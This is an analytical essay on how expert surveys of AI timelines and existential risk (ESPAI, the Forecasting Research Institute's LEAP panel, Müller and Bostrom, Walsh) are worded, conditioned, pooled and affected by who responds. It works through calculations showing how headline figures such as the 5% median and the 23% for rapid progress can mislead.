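Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports objections from researchers AI Impacts invited to the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions, many of which he thought came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. He also objected to questions in which respondents must assume that HLMI will exist, because almost any answer could support alarming conclusions.

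Dietterich has a point about the assumption that HLMI arrives. Someone who gives extremely bad outcomes a 10% chance if HLMI arrives, but gives HLMI only a 50% chance of ever arriving, sees a 5% risk from it. A reader who quotes the 10% without the condition doubles that person's estimate. But only the long-run question includes the assumption, and in 2023 it had the lowest mean of the four questions. If the assumption were inflating the results, that mean should have been higher than the others.

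Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He said it encouraged "baseless speculation" because it asked about extinction without specifying how or when AI would cause it, or what the AI could do. He worried that such vague scenarios distract from more urgent problems.

A question that names no mechanism leaves each respondent to imagine one, so two people who both answer 5% may be imagining different mechanisms. This vagueness didn't necessarily make the numbers too high. The control question is the only version that specifies part of a mechanism, and respondents gave it the highest probability. A survey with several detailed scenarios might produce even larger numbers, because a vivid story can seem more likely than it is. The timing issue Van Erven raises has less effect on the results. Adding a limit of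 100 years lowered the mean only from 16.2% to 14.4%, so most respondents either already had this century or the next in mind or paid little attention to the limit.

Katja Grace told Scientific American that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, though surveys should cover other topics too. In the survey's FAQ, she adds that people had often claimed nobody working in AI was worried, and that even rough guesses can show this is false. She accepts that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and says they are often a better reason for urgent further analysis than for acting on the exact numbers. Another of Dietterich's complaints is similar. He doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully, and would rather fund research that does.

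### Extinction and disempowerment

Grace makes her largest concession about what the respondents were imagining. AI Impacts included disempowerment to cover futures that would effectively end humanity even if some people survived, so nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers to everyone dying. Grace sees some evidence that the share is low. Some respondents described other catastrophes in their comments, and in her experience AI researchers commonly express more concern about issues other than extinction. She agrees that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead, especially if "extinction" brings different causes to mind.

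In 2022 Grace had drawn a more confident conclusion from the explicit questions. Their medians of 5% and 10% were close to the 5% for "extremely bad" outcomes, so she inferred that respondents to the older question had not merely been exaggerating lesser disasters. Grace and colleagues make a similar, more tentative argument in the paper on the 2023 round. The clustering of answers weakens this argument, because so many people choose 5% for anything unlikely but worrying that two questions about rather different events could easily share that median.

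The means fit the argument less well. "Extremely bad" should cover at least as much as extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, yet its mean in 2023 was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the general question. Some respondents may have counted disempowerment as "on balance bad" instead. The format may also matter. On the long-run question, respondents have to divide 100% among five outcomes, so a large number for one leaves less for the others. The general question has a single box, so someone who is unsure can enter 50% without considering other outcomes.

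AI Impacts could ask one random group of respondents about extinction alone and another about permanent disempowerment without extinction. Comparing their answers would show how much it matters that the current question combines the two outcomes. Until then, describing the result as a "5% chance of extinction" is a guess about what respondents meant.

### What counts as plausible

Some surveys ask whether respondents agree with a statement and collect no probabilities. In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers who publish at computational linguistics conferences. Grace and colleagues report that 327 of the 6,323 people in the target population took part. One statement was that it is "plausible" that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Thirty-six percent agreed and 64% disagreed.

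This is a threshold share with an unknown threshold, because each respondent decides how likely something must be to count as plausible. A person who thinks the chance is 5% could reasonably agree, because a 5% chance of nuclear-scale destruction is far from negligible, or disagree, because the catastrophe probably won't happen. The 64% may therefore include many people who see a risk that most governments would take very seriously.

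The share of ESPAI respondents who would call an extremely bad outcome from HLMI plausible depends heavily on the probability they take "plausible" to mean. If the 2023 respondents all took it to mean a chance of at least 5%, 58% would call the outcome plausible. At 10% the figure would be 38%, and at 25% it would be about one in ten. In the 2022 round, three-quarters gave a probability above zero, so a large majority would have called it plausible if any chance counted.

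The surveys differ too much for the closeness of the 36% and ESPAI's 38% to show that "plausible" means roughly 10%. They covered different researchers, and the language researchers considered a catastrophe that could fall well short of extinction but had to happen this century. If the two groups had similar views, this broader event should have seemed more likely than extinction, which would put the language researchers' threshold for "plausible" above 10%.

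Attaching words to probability ranges makes the threshold visible, but it can change the summary. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) reused ESPAI's general question at a Harvard book talk about AI and extinction. They asked respondents to assume that AI companies would be largely unimpeded by outside intervention. They also replaced the empty box with seven ranges, including "Under 5% (very unlikely or impossible)" and "5–20% (unlikely)", and counted each answer as the midpoint of its range.

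Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median answer beforehand was in the 40–60% range. Kestin and Soares compare this with ESPAI's median of 5%, and acknowledge that the self-selected audience, the extra instruction and the use of ranges could all have contributed to the gap. The ranges alone would have raised ESPAI's median to 12.5%, because someone who typed 5% would have had to choose "5–20%", which is counted as its midpoint.

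## Conditional forecasts and forecasts of what other experts will say

The 5% median from ESPAI's long-run risk question is conditional on HLMI existing. The Forecasting Research Institute uses such conditions much more often in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public that began in June 2025. In some LEAP questions, panelists also predict what the panel will say years later. Both techniques can be useful, but people who quote the results often leave out the condition, or the fact that the forecast is about the panel's later answers, which changes what the number means.

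### An 80% chance, and then a date

LEAP's eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included a question in two parts about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this to happen, if it does. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI means a commercially available system that meets two criteria:

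- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

A footnote to the same post gives a different definition, in which a commercial system beats "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This definition is harder to meet because the system has to beat the best person rather than someone in the top tenth, but it also sets no cost limit and doesn't require success in every occupation, which makes it easier. Panelists presumably saw the longer definition, since the post presents it as part of the question.

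The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority will agree before 2100. Assuming this happens, the median expert forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. The post's heading shortens the expert result to "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which sounds like an even chance of AGI by that year.

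The 2050 date is conditional on a majority agreeing this century, so it leaves out the 20% chance that no majority does. The overall chance by a given year is the chance of majority agreement before 2100 multiplied by the conditional chance for that year.

| By | Chance, if a majority agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
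| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. The conditional chance of 62.5% is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional 50% year is about 2057. That year is sensitive to the 80% figure. If the median expert had given a 90% chance before 2100, it would be about 2053, and with 70% it would be about 2063.

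This calculation treats the medians as if they all came from one person, but they came from separate answers, and the median of a product need not equal the product of the medians. An example with three invented experts shows how far apart the two can be.

| Expert | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 40% |
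| C | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 27% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the middle expert's overall chance is 27%. The two differ because Expert C thinks AGI will come soon or probably not at all this century, a view someone might hold if they expect current methods either to succeed quickly or to stall. If the experts who are surest of AGI also expect it earliest, multiplying the medians gives the right answer. Most of the panel is probably closer to that pattern, but 2057 is still only an estimate. The institute has both answers from each expert, so it could calculate each expert's overall forecast and publish the median.

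ESPAI's 2047 should be compared with a LEAP date of around 2057 rather than 2050, because the ESPAI curve already includes people who think HLMI may never arrive. LEAP's milestone is also easier in most respects, since it leaves out physical work and allows for higher costs and some unfinished tasks. But LEAP panelists forecast when a majority will agree that AGI exists, which could be some years after it does.

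The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a similar pair of results from LEAP's ninth survey, held in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Experts gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives an overall chance of 31% by 2035, so quoting "even odds by 2035" without the condition overstates the forecast by more than half.

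### Forecasts that assume rapid progress

The institute has also written three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030, and it often asks for forecasts that assume one of them. The scenarios describe capabilities, whether or not anyone uses them, and a capability counts only if AI can do the work about as cheaply and reliably as a human professional.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
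|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI can do about half of those that take an experienced person 8 hours | Almost all that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Rapid but incremental advances, with human assistants | Years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels fit to publish after normal editing | Novels of Pulitzer Prize quality |
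| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do it in any US home as fast as most people | Do it in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used these scenarios in a survey of economists and several other groups between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants first forecast the US economy taking everything into account, then forecast it again assuming each scenario in turn.

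| Median economist's forecast | Everything considered | Assuming rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labor force participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 55.0% |

Karger and colleagues calculate that the extra point of growth on the rapid path would make the US economy 25% larger in 2050 than it would be on the unconditional path.

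The unconditional forecasts stay close to recent growth partly because economists gave the rapid scenario an average chance of only 14%. If growth in the late 2040s is 3.5% in that scenario and 2.5% overall, it must average about 2.3% in the other two. This calculation is rough because the growth figures are medians, but it shows that economists can expect rapid AI progress to raise growth considerably without raising their unconditional forecast much. The researchers checked whether each participant's answers were consistent in this way and invited participants to revise any that were not.

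The figure of about 10 million lost jobs in the paper's abstract is also conditional. Economists expected 59.2% of adults to be in the labor force in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 55.0% if it is rapid. The difference of 4.2 points is about 11 million people, rounded down in the abstract. The unconditional forecast was 58.3%, which is 0.9 points, or roughly 2.4 million people, below the slow-progress forecast. Karger and colleagues add that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from a slow one in other ways too, so the gap does not isolate the effect of AI.

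Conditional forecasts let researchers find out what people disagree about. Two economists may forecast different growth because one expects better AI, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. Unconditional questions alone can't separate these two reasons. Using conditional forecasts, Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the effects of the same AI explained most of the variation in long-run forecasts.

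LEAP's ninth survey used the same scenarios for a much worse outcome, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Both figures are conditional, so calculating the experts' overall estimate of the risk would also require a forecast for the moderate scenario and the probability of each of the three scenarios. Some headlines do include the condition, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, where one of the forecasts is a ten-year rise in life expectancy.

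### How a vote share became a 23% chance

LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, seemed to supply the missing probabilities. The first version of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 10 November 2025) reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. These figures are means, which the researchers chose because each person's three answers had to total 100%. The median for the rapid scenario was 20%, and the middle half of experts answered between 10% and 30%.

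But the panelists had predicted "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match for AI progress at the end of 2030, not the probability of each scenario. The institute plans to ask the panel, or a similar one, to make that choice in December 2030.

Bouchard noticed the mismatch within days and compared it to an election, where a candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote could easily have an 80% or 90% chance of winning. The pseudonymous Effective Altruism Forum writer titotal raised the point with the institute and later published a worked example.

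Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be rapid. The panelist also thinks that the panel as a whole has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and a 20% chance of choosing it by mistake if not. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%

For the vote share, titotal imagines a panel of 57. If progress is rapid, 49 of them vote for "rapid", and if it isn't, 11 do. (The post has 13 at one point, but its results fit 11.) The average number of votes is

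0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 11 ≈ 20

which is 35% of the panel. That is the best answer if the institute scores forecasts by squared error, as it does for LEAP's numerical estimates. With absolute error, the best answer would be the median outcome, 11 votes or about 20%. The same belief of 23% can therefore lead to an answer of 36%, 35% or 20%, depending on the question and the scoring rule.

Working backwards is more troubling for the published figure. If s is the predicted vote share, a is the share who would choose "rapid" when progress is rapid, and b is the share who would choose it when progress isn't, the panelist's own probability is

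p = (s − b) / (a − b)

With titotal's voting pattern, a panelist who predicted a 23% share would believe rapid progress had only about a 6% chance. That chance would be 16% if one panelist in ten would choose wrongly whether or not rapid progress occurred, and 23% if the panel were certain to be unanimous and correct. Experts who followed the wording exactly may therefore have thought rapid progress much less likely than the paper reported.

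Nobody knows how many panelists predicted votes, as the question asked. It came with more than two pages of scenarios, and nothing at the end reminded panelists that they were predicting votes. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it. The survey's writers described the forecast in three ways: as a vote share in the question, as the probability of what panelists would choose in a footnote, and as a plain probability in the main text. titotal argues that if the writers could mix these up, many respondents probably did too. The 23% is most likely an average of answers to different questions.

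By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the paper and its announcement. In the revised text, the average expert predicts that 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. This is accurate, but it does not tell readers how likely experts think rapid progress is, which is what most of them wanted to know.

The paper contains another 23%, which is easy to confuse with the experts' average prediction about a vote. It is the share of experts whose own median forecast had AI solving at least 90% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2030.

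### Why ask about a panel at all

The institute asks about votes mainly because it can score the answers. No official statistic will settle whether AI progress up to 2030 was "rapid", and people may still disagree afterwards. A vote produces a definite result, so the institute can reward accurate forecasters and learn which groups predict well. Connacher Murphy, replying to Bouchard in a personal capacity, defended this as a way to use a group's judgment when no outside measurement exists.

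Ezra Karger gave titotal a second reason for asking panelists to predict what other experts will say. If a panelist will call progress rapid whatever happens, his own opinion is worthless as a forecast, but his prediction of what his peers will say could still be useful. A commenter on titotal's post added that researchers often ask about other people's views because respondents may be franker when they aren't describing their own.

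Scoring does help with one of Bouchard's objections. Bouchard imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. Since nearly all of them will agree either way, Bouchard reasoned that someone who thinks an eruption 51% likely should answer 100%, and someone who thinks it 49% likely should answer 0%. If answers are scored by squared error, though, the best answers are about 51% and 49%. When a panel is sure to be unanimous and correct, the predicted vote share equals the probability of the event, provided respondents know to average over the possible outcomes.

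Experts are less likely to agree about AI progress than about whether a volcano has erupted. LEAP's panelists disagreed even about the present. According to Murphy, some thought that AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025, while one expert called the rapid scenario "unhinged". The vote in 2030 is likely to be split whatever happens, and a split vote makes the predicted share differ from the probability.

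Karger's example of Bob also has a weakness. As titotal points out, a panelist who predicts a 50% vote for "rapid" may think that rapid progress is 50% likely and that the panel will recognize it. Another may give the same answer because they expect the panel to vote at random. The institute can't distinguish these views with one question, so titotal suggests that it first ask panelists for their own probability, then add one or two questions about the panel that it can score.

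The institute already asks some questions that it can't score. In the same survey, panelists gave probabilities for how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies, from a leading brand of windshield wipers to the rise of humans. The institute noted that this question was "inherently subjective" and would never have an official answer, and offered prizes for the best explanations instead. It could have treated the three scenarios the same way. Karger replied that the paper has five main findings, each with several pieces of evidence, and that the error affects none of them much. titotal accepts that the rest of the paper stands, but considers the scenario question the closest to what most readers want to know.

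Two of the later surveys ask for the probability of a panel's verdict instead of a share of votes. The 2026 AGI question is about whether more than half of the panel will agree, so the 80% is a probability. Karger and colleagues asked economists how likely a panel of experts was to judge each scenario the best match, which produced the 14% for rapid progress. Their survey began before the dispute over LEAP, so its wording was not a response to that dispute. In their introduction, Karger and colleagues describe these answers as the probability that the world will end up in each scenario, which again assumes that the panel will judge correctly.

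The public's average for the rapid scenario was 18% in the economists' survey and 26% in LEAP. The change in wording may explain part of the gap, but the surveys also differed in timing and participants.

### A slow scenario with dishwashing robots

Bouchard's first complaint was that the question gave panelists no option for a future in which AI barely improves. Even in the slow scenario, household robots can load a dishwasher, AI can write songs as good as a major label's, and software can book a family holiday as well as a discerning travel agent. Bouchard considered this close to AGI. Calling so much progress "slow" could also lead people to treat it as the least they should expect.

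Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, replied that panelists were choosing the best match of three scenarios, so "slow" would still be the closest description if AI fell short of it. He also thought that most of the capabilities in the slow scenario were close to what AI could already do in 2025. Bouchard's best counterexample was the scenario's robots, which do some household chores. At the time, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032, more than a year after the slow scenario has robots doing some of the same chores.

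Tereick is right that a pessimist could answer the question without contradiction, but his reply doesn't rule out an effect on the numbers. Someone who sees three levels of progress may assume the middle one is the designers' best guess, and the average expert did give nearly half of the votes to "moderate". Tereick argued that the answers showed no sign of a strong effect. Bouchard replied that nobody can tell from one version of a question, just as nobody would have found the gap between tasks and occupations if ESPAI had asked only about tasks.

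The lack of a lower option also makes the 28% for "slow" hard to interpret. The summary in the paper's first version described it as the chance that progress "will plateau at close-to-current levels". But "slow" would have covered both a plateau and a future with dishwashing robots and AI that does half of all day-long freelance software jobs, and the published figures don't show how much of the 28% belongs to each.

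Murphy defended the short list as a compromise, since every extra scenario makes the survey longer and tired respondents give worse answers. The institute had tested versions with a section on what AI could already do, and Murphy agreed that people's views of current AI affect their answers. A fourth scenario in which AI stays roughly as it was in 2025 would add only a paragraph. The institute could show it to a random half of the panel and measure how many votes for "slow" were really predictions of a plateau, and whether the extra option also drew votes from "moderate" and "rapid".

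## Whose answers are pooled

Counting every respondent equally gives the most weight to whichever groups the organizers invited in large numbers and persuaded to reply. If those groups expect AI sooner than others do, the pooled date will be early, however carefully analysts fit and average the curves.

### Four groups and one date

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups conducted in 2012 and 2013. Respondents estimated when machines could do most jobs at least as well as a typical person, and how likely such machines were to lead to an existential catastrophe.

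| Group | Responses | Response rate | Median year for an even chance | Mean chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 18% |

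The pooled median of 2040 is the same as the AGI group's, while the other three groups' medians are at least eight years later. People from the AGI conferences supplied 42% of the answers, partly because they were the most likely to reply. Without them, the pooled median would have been between 2048 and 2050, because the median of several groups combined can't fall outside the range of their separate medians. Müller and Bostrom's abstract gives the date as "around 2040-2050". That range covers all four medians, but readers can't tell from it that the early end comes from a single group.

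The pooled risk depends even more on the weights. With one vote per response, the mean chance of catastrophe is

(43 × 18% + 72 × 24% + 26 × 6% + 29 × 8%) / 170 = 17%

The published figure is 18%, and rounding probably explains the difference. If each group counts equally, the mean is 14%. If groups are weighted by the number of people invited, it is 12%, because this gives more weight to the Greek association, which had about 250 members but few replies. The Greek association and the most-cited authors, whom Müller and Bostrom call the "technical" groups, together have a mean of 7%. Surveys usually count each response equally, but this gives a group more weight when more of its members choose to reply.

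Müller and Bostrom also left people who ticked "never" out of the averages. Seven did so for the even-chance date and 28 for the date with a 90% chance. Excluding them hardly affects the even-chance date. But the 90% date, 2075, is the median answer from at most 142 people who thought the chance would reach 90% at some point. If "never" counts as later than any year, the median of all 170 answers is at about the 60th percentile of those 142, so it is probably later than 2075. ESPAI, by contrast, keeps such people in the data.

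Other skeptics are missing from the data. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had given a keynote at one of the conferences, refused to respond to "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents to answer. The three who did gave no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but the other 25 still didn't answer.

### The same question for other researchers

The AI researcher Toby Walsh suspected that the AGI group had made the date too early. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), he gave three other groups the same definition. The median date for an even chance was 2061 among 200 authors from two general AI conferences and 2065 among 101 robotics researchers. Among 548 readers of an article on the news site The Conversation, it was 2039, almost the same as the median for Müller and Bostrom's experts.

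The AGI group can't explain the whole difference between the two surveys, because Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors gave 2050, which is still 11 years earlier than the date Walsh's AI authors gave. The questionnaires also differed. Walsh's respondents could choose one of six dates between 2025 and 2100, "after 2100" or "never", while Müller and Bostrom's could enter any year up to 5000. Walsh's respondents had also just judged whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation, and ESPAI's results for FAOL suggest that thinking about particular jobs first may lead to later dates. But The Conversation's readers filled in the same form as the experts, so the 22-year difference between their answer and the AI authors' must come from who they were.

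In their paper on the 2016 ESPAI round, Grace and colleagues call Walsh's question "almost identical" to theirs and take the similar dates as a sign that their results hold beyond machine learning. ESPAI's definition is much harder to meet than Walsh's because it covers every task. If the two groups had the same expectations, ESPAI's date should have been clearly later, so the similar dates support that conclusion less than they seem to.

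### Respondents from Asia and North America

In the 2016 ESPAI sample, the pooled forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years for respondents who took their first degree in Asia and within 74 years for those who took it in North America. For China and the United States alone, the figures were 28 and 76 years. Many of those who graduated in Asia were working or studying elsewhere by the time of the survey. In the regression on individual forecasts, North American graduates gave dates about 2.9 times as far away as those who graduated in Asia, after allowing for gender, seniority, citations and answer format.

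The gap between the two groups varied by question. Their answers differed by less than six months for truck drivers (10.2 and 10.6 years), about ten years for surgeons, and 64 years for full automation of labor. European graduates, not Asian ones, gave the earliest date for automating the job of AI researcher.

Grace and colleagues report that Asian graduates expected HLMI significantly sooner than North American graduates in all three rounds from 2016 to 2023. In 2023 the Asian graduates' date was 11 years earlier than that of everyone else combined. We can't conclude that the gap shrank from 44 years to 11, because the 2023 comparison includes Europeans, whose 2016 forecasts were closer than the North Americans' to those of the Asian graduates.

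An example shows how the mix of respondents affects a pooled date. Take two groups whose curves reach 50% after 30 and 74 years, as in 2016, and give both the gamma curve with k = 1. After t years, the probabilities are

- Asia: 1 − 2^(−t/30)
- North America: 1 − 2^(−t/74)

After 46 years, the two groups' probabilities are 65% and 35%. If the groups are the same size, the mean is 50% and the pooled date is 2062, 46 years after 2016, but a different mix of the two groups would give a different date.

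| Asian graduates | North American graduates | Years until the mean reaches 50% | Pooled date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 37 | 2053 |
| 50% | 50% | 46 | 2062 |
| 25% | 75% | 58 | 2074 |

The pooled date moves by 21 years without anyone changing an answer.

Correcting ESPAI for who replied would have a much smaller effect. In 2016, 31% of respondents and 34% of a sample of non-respondents had studied in Asia, compared with 25% and 22% for North America. Weighting the example to match everyone invited would move the date about two years earlier. In 2023, people who had studied in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and by a rough calculation the correction would be less than a year. Weighting respondents by citations or seniority would matter even less, because neither predicted the HLMI forecasts.

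Choosing a different population could matter more. Authors who published at six venues are a reasonable group to survey, but so are the staff of AI companies, or an equal number of researchers from each country. A survey meant to describe a group's views should weight answers to match that group's membership. A forecast of when HLMI will arrive should instead give more weight to people who are more likely to be right, and nobody knows whether those are the Asian or the North American graduates.

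Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* quotes Katja Grace's reply when a podcast host asked whether such differences made the results worthless. She said that even very noisy answers can provide "some good evidence" when averaged. The article's author was not persuaded. Averaging cancels errors that vary randomly from person to person, but when two groups disagree, the average falls between them at a point that depends on how many people from each group took part.

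### Panels, safety leaders and volunteers

More recent surveys differ by up to 20 years, and they asked very different people.

| Group | Survey | Milestone | Median year for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers in a forecasting contest | 2025 round | AI is better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI could fully automate more than 90% of roles in the 2025 economy | 2033 |
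| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all their non-physical tasks | 2047, if a majority of the panel agrees by 2100 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, on the same condition |

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports on the previous year's contest entrants. Its leaderboard lists 413 people who chose to predict AI benchmarks and revenues. The safety leaders were attending the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting about risks to humanity's survival, and had agreed to let the organizers publish their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute recruits its LEAP experts more widely, from AI science, industry, policy research and economics.

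The definitions do not obviously explain the gap between the safety leaders and the LEAP experts. The safety leaders' milestone includes physical jobs, which should make their date later, and several of them commented that it did. LEAP's date could be later because its milestone covers every mainly non-physical occupation, while the safety leaders' allows AI to fail at up to a tenth of roles. LEAP's milestone also has to wait for the panel to agree. But it would be surprising if these differences added up to 17 years.

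Selection is a more likely explanation. Someone who expects AGI in 2080 has less reason to make AI safety a career, or to enter a contest about the coming year's AI progress. Half of the safety leaders gave dates between 2031 and 2036, and they agree this closely partly because people with much later dates tend not to be at the meeting. These groups could still be right, since people may have joined the field because they saw the evidence sooner than others did.

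The differences are larger for risk. In the XPT, the 2022 tournament on long-run catastrophes, superforecasters gave a median 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave 3%. Grace and colleagues also list medians of 2% for experts on nuclear and biological risks and 4.75% for 15 specialists in existential risk generally. A single median for the whole tournament would fall between 0.38% and 4.75%, depending largely on how many of each group the organizers had recruited. The group medians are also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts.

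The safety leaders' median was 25% and their mean was 34%. They estimated the chance of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 from any cause, and at least one of them put extinction alone below 10%. The superforecasters answered a different question, so the 66-fold gap between their 0.38% and the safety leaders' 25% doesn't measure disagreement alone. ESPAI's question about extinction or disempowerment from AI within 100 years is a closer match. In 2023, the median answer to it was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. The safety leaders' median is five times as high as ESPAI's, but their mean is only 2.4 times as high.

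Organizers can avoid choosing weights by reporting each group's answers separately. In their survey about the US economy, Karger and colleagues compare academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. Readers who want one forecast then have to decide which groups to trust.

### People who did not answer

ESPAI's organizers select people by their publications, but 85% of those they reached in 2023 did not take part. Critics suspect that researchers who worry about AI are more willing to answer, and that the $50 payment for taking part attracts students more than well-paid engineers.

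Respondents were more junior than non-respondents. In 2016 they had been in the field for an average of 8.6 years, and non-respondents for 11.1. In 2023, researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.

Respondents' seniority seems to have had only a modest effect on the risk figures. In 2023, 58% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 59% of those with at least 1,000 citations and 56% of those with at least 10,000. Experience in the field made a little more difference. Among respondents with at least 20 years in their current field, the share was 48%, so their median must be below the headline figure of 5%. Grace and colleagues still reasonably conclude that seniority had little effect.

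Bias from worried people being readier to respond is harder to measure. Suppose that a share s of respondents hold some view, and that people with this view are r times as likely to respond as everyone else. The share among everyone invited is then

p = s / [s + r(1 − s)]

In January 2024, in the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered a hypothetical case in which 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and such people were three times as likely to respond as others. The share among everyone invited would then be 18%, which he rounded to 20%. He called this a significant revision from 40%, but probably no larger than other sources of error.

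The same formula shows which results are fragile. On the long-run question, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. For the true share to be only 10%, people with that view would have to be 5.5 times as likely to respond, with about 57% of them replying and 10% of everyone else. That is hard to believe when the invitation didn't mention risk. A much smaller difference in response rates could lower the 5% median. If 17.4% of the people who would give at least 5% responded, and 12.7% of the others did, each group would make up half of everyone invited. Any larger difference would put the true median below 5%.

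AI Impacts has several reasons to think that the bias was small. In 2022, Grace tried invitations with different organizations' logos, including one known for its concern about AI risk, and found similar response rates, though she says this was not a careful experiment. Only 10% of the 2023 respondents called the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest, so committed safety researchers can't have made up much of the sample. Asian graduates, who gave higher extinction risks, were less likely to respond, which would make the published risk too low.

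Some people do refuse because of their opinions. When AI Impacts asked non-respondents for their reasons in 2024, only 12 replied, and two of them wanted to avoid consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down. Grace mentions 10% as a possible share of non-respondents with motives like these, though she doubts it is that high. Suppose the share is 10%, all of these people would have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents resemble the respondents. Then 53% of everyone invited would still give at least 5%, and the median would not change.

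Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything. If they had all answered the long-run question with less than 5%, the share giving at least 5% would have dropped from 58% to 49%. This is an extreme assumption, because the survey first mentions extinction on its third page and many of them had probably left before reaching it.

The best evidence that the headline median doesn't depend on people with a special interest in AI risk comes from respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of such machines. Their median probability for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. The median for people who had thought about it a lot was 9%.

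That evidence can't rule out selection among people who have thought little about the subject. One researcher may have ignored it because it sounds like science fiction, and may delete a survey about the future for the same reason. Another may have ignored it for lack of time, feel slightly uneasy about that and fill in the survey. Both would say they had thought "very little" about the subject, but the data would include only the second. The median also changes little when answers shift, because so many people answer exactly 5%. Grace and colleagues acknowledge in the 2016 paper that they could not rule out bias from characteristics they had not measured.

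RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of the AI researchers surveyed were most worried about extinction. This is weak evidence for the critics' suspicion, because a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The survey also had a response rate of 4%, according to AI Impacts, so it is at least as open to selective response as ESPAI.

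Offering larger payments would test this more directly. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* proposed inviting a random sample of about 4,000 researchers and offering each $100, and Grace has suggested paying some respondents much more than $50. If AI Impacts randomly offered some people $50 and others several hundred dollars, the respondents offered more should include more of the researchers who usually decline. Lower risk estimates in that group would suggest that the usual respondents are more worried than their colleagues. Similar estimates would be reassuring if the extra money had raised the response rate substantially.

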